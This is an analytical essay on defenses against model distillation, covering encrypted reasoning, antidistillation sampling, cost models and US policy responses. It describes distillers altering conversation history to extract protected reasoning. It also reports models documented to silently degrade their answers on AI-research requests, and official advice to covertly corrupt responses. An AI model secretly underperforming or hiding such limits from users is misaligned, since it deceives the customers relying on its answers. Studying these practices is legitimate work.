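Anthropic's strongest defenses protect Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. According to 许, Anthropic trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 percent, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent, or about 43 fewer problems. Summaries are therefore less useful to a distiller, but the 71.8 percent score suggests that a student can still learn a good deal from them. How much is unclear without the student's score before training.

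With each new request, an API customer's program sends back Claude's earlier reasoning in encrypted form. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that distillers had often altered the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Anthropic's servers now check that the conversation is unchanged. If it isn't, they return an error or, if the developer prefers, remove the reasoning and let Claude answer without it.

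Anthropic first applied the rule to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, then extended it to all API accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several recent models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for a distiller to continue saved conversations after a ban and protects private information in leaked transcripts.

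Honest developers also alter conversations. A program may shorten a long exchange to save money, insert a reminder or give Claude a new tool halfway through a task. Anthropic offers replacements for these functions, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. If they let the servers remove the reasoning instead, Claude may have to repeat it, and the customer pays for the extra text. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps need not change anything, so the burden falls mostly on companies that build their own products, some of which compete with Anthropic's.

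OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a similar approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models learned programming and defensive security better from exact reasoning than from summaries, which agrees with Anthropic's experiment.

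O'Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning to make the model harder to copy also deprives customers of information they need to supervise AI agents. The reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a customer who cannot see it may not notice until the agent has deleted something. A summary helps somewhat, but it can leave out the step where the agent went wrong.

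### What the 90 to 99 percent figure measures

Anthropic's October update, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), reports that distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data, though Anthropic describes the evidence as "early". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, specifies that the measure is the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract, which it quotes as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

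The figure therefore covers only Claude's reasoning. A company can still train on Claude's final answers or use Claude as a grader or task writer. If distillers change their methods, these other kinds of requests could even increase while extracted reasoning falls.

Only Anthropic can count these tokens, and its count leaves out any extraction it fails to detect. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 units of reasoning, all of which Anthropic detected, and now extract 20, of which it detects 5. Anthropic would report a fall of 95 percent, but the real fall would be 80 percent. An outside auditor could test for undetected extraction by trying to extract reasoning through accounts that Anthropic's staff did not know about.

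The difference between a 90 percent cut and a 99 percent cut is also large. If distillers had been extracting 100 billion reasoning tokens, a 90 percent cut would leave them 10 billion, about the size of the OpenThoughts 3 fine-tuning set. A 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion, still twice the size of Tülu 3's. Distillers would have much less variety to choose from, but a small number of well-chosen examples can be valuable, as the s1 experiment showed with only 1,000.

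OpenAI's figure instead measures the success rate of attacks in a test. The test can be repeated on each new model, so it is better for comparing defenses, but real attackers may use methods the testers did not think of. Even at a 0.2 percent success rate, a million attempts would produce about 2,000 successes. This is a reason to limit accounts as well as protect the reasoning, since an account that needs 500 attempts for each success is much easier to notice.

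### Altering answers so that they teach less

A company can also change the text itself. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to choose a teacher's words so that they are still useful to a reader but less useful for training. The teacher normally picks each token according to its probability *q*. The method gives each token a new score:

*s* = ln *q* / *T* + *λd*

*T* is the temperature, and *d* estimates how much training on that token would worsen a student's performance. The company cannot see the real student, so it calculates *d* with a stand-in model. The number *λ* sets how strong this effect is. The new probability of each token is proportional to *e* raised to the power *s*.

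In the earlier example, the teacher completed "She poured the tea into a" with "cup" 70 percent of the time, "mug" 25 percent and "shoe" 5 percent. Suppose *T* and *λ* are both 1, and *d* is 1 for "mug" and 0 for the other words. The probabilities become about 49, 48 and 3 percent, and the reader loses little because "mug" is a good answer. But if *d* is 1 for "shoe" and 0 for the others, the teacher writes "shoe" about 13 percent of the time. A larger *λ* does more harm to both the student and the answers customers receive.

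The researchers tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems. In a talk for FAR.AI, *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter explained that when the teacher still solved 80 percent of the problems, its altered reasoning reduced the student's accuracy from 62 to about 45 percent. Most of the altered reasoning looked reasonable, but fragments of computer code appeared in a problem about middle-school students and money. Kolter expected that people could get around the method if they tried. The results also come from mathematics, where a wrong final answer is easy to see, and are little evidence of how the method would work for legal advice or a large program.

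In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to reduce what the distiller gains. The alteration has to stay secret to work. Distillers know at once when they lose an account and can open another, but they may train on slightly worse answers for months without noticing. However, the advisory also reports that Chinese developers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

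Secrecy also makes the advice dangerous for honest customers. A customer whose request is blocked can complain, rephrase it or use another model, but one who receives a subtly worse repair to a billing program may install it and never learn why it failed. As the calculation above shows, innocent people can easily make up a large share of those a classifier flags. A company would also find it hard to defend charging them for answers it had deliberately made worse when the practice became public.

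Anthropic drew criticism in June 2026 for hidden limits on its Fable and Mythos models. The models' documentation stated that they would detect requests about developing frontier models and limit their own effectiveness without telling the user. The measure was meant to slow AI research that might let models improve themselves, not to prevent distillation. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to questions about subjects such as AI chip design in order to hold back research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals.

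Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible after an outcry among researchers, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), which links to a report in Wired. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees each time this happens. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and wrongly affect fewer people. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company nevertheless concluded that hiding the limit had been "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

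The same reasoning applies to secret changes aimed at distillers, though the case for secrecy is somewhat stronger because a distiller may be using a false identity and has less claim to an honest answer. Anthropic's checks on encrypted reasoning are open, and its servers notify the developer when they remove something. A company following the agencies' advice could limit the harm by altering only the reasoning and leaving the final answer correct, having a person review each suspect, and letting an auditor see which accounts received altered reasoning.

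### Cooperation among American companies

A distiller who loses access to Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini. The agencies report that Chinese developers spread their requests over several providers so that no single company sees the whole operation. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It has since reportedly begun working with OpenAI and Google to counter Chinese distillation. In September, the agencies recommended that companies compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

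Companies that share information can discover that accounts which look unremarkable at each company belong to one operation. Sharing can also spread one company's mistake to the others. A customer wrongly flagged by Anthropic could lose access to models from other American companies that had no complaint. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and letting each recipient judge it, rather than circulating a list of customers to refuse.

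Defenses also need to allow distillation that the model's owner permits. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that it wanted to raise awareness of unauthorized distillation without discouraging authorized projects, such as adapting a model for the life sciences. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image model into smaller versions that anyone can download. A clear way to apply for permission would let a company identify authorized projects without guessing from traffic.

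Money is an obstacle to cooperation. According to 许, Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It acknowledged that doing nothing is easier, because defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Distillers blocked by one company may also take their business to a competitor. Anthropic therefore urged other developers and the platforms that host models to build similar defenses. This would serve its commercial interests, since competitors would bear the same costs, but defending one model also does little if distillers can use an equally good one elsewhere.

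### The White House, the State Department and Congress

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote to the heads of federal departments that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract abilities from American models, as Asia Times reported. The administration promised to share information about these campaigns with American AI companies and help them detect unauthorized extraction. It would also work with the industry on ways to hold those responsible to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

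The memorandum set no specific penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called for ways to hold distillers accountable and for policy that links distillation to advanced chip access. The September advisory later partly fulfilled the promise to share information.

The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) also reported Kratsios's caveat that the copies do not match the originals' full performance. This is a reason to be careful with estimates that treat each distilled model as the loss of an American one. Five months later, the agencies described distillation as the core of the accused companies' development. Both statements can be true, because a distilled model may depend heavily on the original and still perform worse, but the agencies' claim gives more support to severe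 penalties and has less evidence behind it.

The State Department raised the matter in a diplomatic cable. Foreign governments could help, since Anthropic traced many of the accounts in Moonshot's alleged forwarding operation to Singapore and Japan. But a cable cannot oblige them to investigate resellers, and their own citizens who are customers may like the resellers' low prices.

Government Executive (2026) reported that a June 2026 presidential memorandum on the military's use of AI directed officials, including the defense secretary and the NSA director, to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* quotes the memorandum as referring to "willing private-sector companies", so participation is voluntary. The policy is hard for outsiders to judge because part of it is in a classified annex.

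Congress has considered going further. Members of the House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April, The Next Web reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess attacks that extract models' abilities and publish a list of those responsible, and would let the administration impose sanctions on them. The bill has bipartisan support, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026). Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, planned a separate sanctions bill.

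| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Share intelligence, help companies detect distillation, explore penalties | Issued 23 April 2026 |
| State Department cable | Raise the issue abroad | Sent |
| Presidential memorandum on military AI | Develop protections with willing companies | Issued June 2026 |
| H.R. 8283 | Require assessments, publish a list, authorize sanctions | Pending after committee approval on 22 April 2026 |
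| Hagerty and Kim's bill | Impose sanctions | Planned |

Any bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The United States is not publicly known to have sanctioned any developer for distillation. The October 2026 sanctions against Linwei Ding's company and the incubator MiraclePlus concerned documents stolen from Google.

Sanctions could penalize companies that an American court cannot reach, and they would require much less proof than a trial. That makes the assessments in H.R. 8283 useful, provided the government publishes enough for others to check. If a sanctions list contained mistakes like those in the September advisory, it could cut an innocent company off from customers and banks. China has already threatened countermeasures, and American businesses that build on Qwen or Kimi would need to know whether they could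 keep using those models.

Anthropic has requested information sharing more clearly than any of the other measures. In March 2025 it asked for channels between laboratories and intelligence agencies, and in February 2026 for a coordinated response by companies, cloud providers and policymakers. The February post argued for export controls but did not ask for sanctions. In June Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, on which both Hagerty and Kim sit, and noted that Alibaba is listed and does business in the United States. Those facts are mainly useful to lawmakers considering penalties.

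### Whether raising the cost is enough

Anthropic has long banned accounts used for distillation, but distillers, allegedly including Alibaba, have kept coming back. In another case Anthropic describes, a platform gave biology researchers access to Claude from countries where it is not available. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the network behind them and informed other laboratories, but the operator was back within days. Developers can also buy logged conversations without going through Anthropic, and keep using data they collected before the new defenses were introduced.

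This is good evidence that bans alone cannot stop distillation. It is weaker evidence against the newer defenses, which reduce what each account can obtain. A reseller's logs still contain Claude's answers, but the reasoning is encrypted, and on several models another customer's account can no longer use it. In Lù and Reddy's experiment with web tasks, most of the student model's gain disappeared without the teacher's reasoning. If the same is true of programming agents, logs without reasoning are worth much less to a buyer.

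Supporters of these defenses do not claim that they can stop every attempt. In its March 2026 memo, IAPS called industry defenses "necessary, but insufficient" and presented action against distillation as one layer of protection that raises the cost of acquiring advanced abilities. The cost of each usable reasoning trace is roughly:

*C* = (*a* + *b*/*n*) / *p*

Here *a* is the price of one attempt, *b* the cost of replacing a banned account, *n* the number of attempts an account makes before a ban, and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. Detection lowers *n*, identity checks raise *b*, and protecting the reasoning lowers *p*.

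Suppose an attempt costs one cent, a new account costs $10 and each account lasts for 1,000 attempts. Each attempt then costs two cents, including its share of the account. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its small R1 models. At OpenAI's earlier success rate of 54 percent, a trace costs about four cents, and 800,000 of them cost about $30,000. At 0.2 percent, a trace costs $10 and the whole set costs $8 million. The developer would also have to make 400 million attempts through 400,000 accounts, which would be very hard to hide. The prices are invented, and attackers would look for methods that work more often, but the example shows how imperfect defenses can work well together.

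A large company might still pay $8 million if the alternative were a year of research, but it would be less likely to if it could get nearly as much from an open-weight teacher, paid experts or more reinforcement learning. The defenses therefore succeed when Claude's reasoning costs more than these substitutes, even if some of it still leaks. However, they may do little to slow Chinese developers, who can give up on Claude and use the substitutes instead.

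In this example, the cost of 1,000 traces, the number used in the s1 experiment, rises from about $37 to $10,000. That might deter a university group, but it would not deter a company with thousands of chips. Raising the cost works best against campaigns that need a lot of Claude's reasoning, and poorly against a developer that knows exactly which few examples it wants.

The defenses introduced since August have at least changed access to American models, which would let researchers compare accused and unaccused Chinese developers before and after the change. They would have to wait for models trained mostly on data collected since then.
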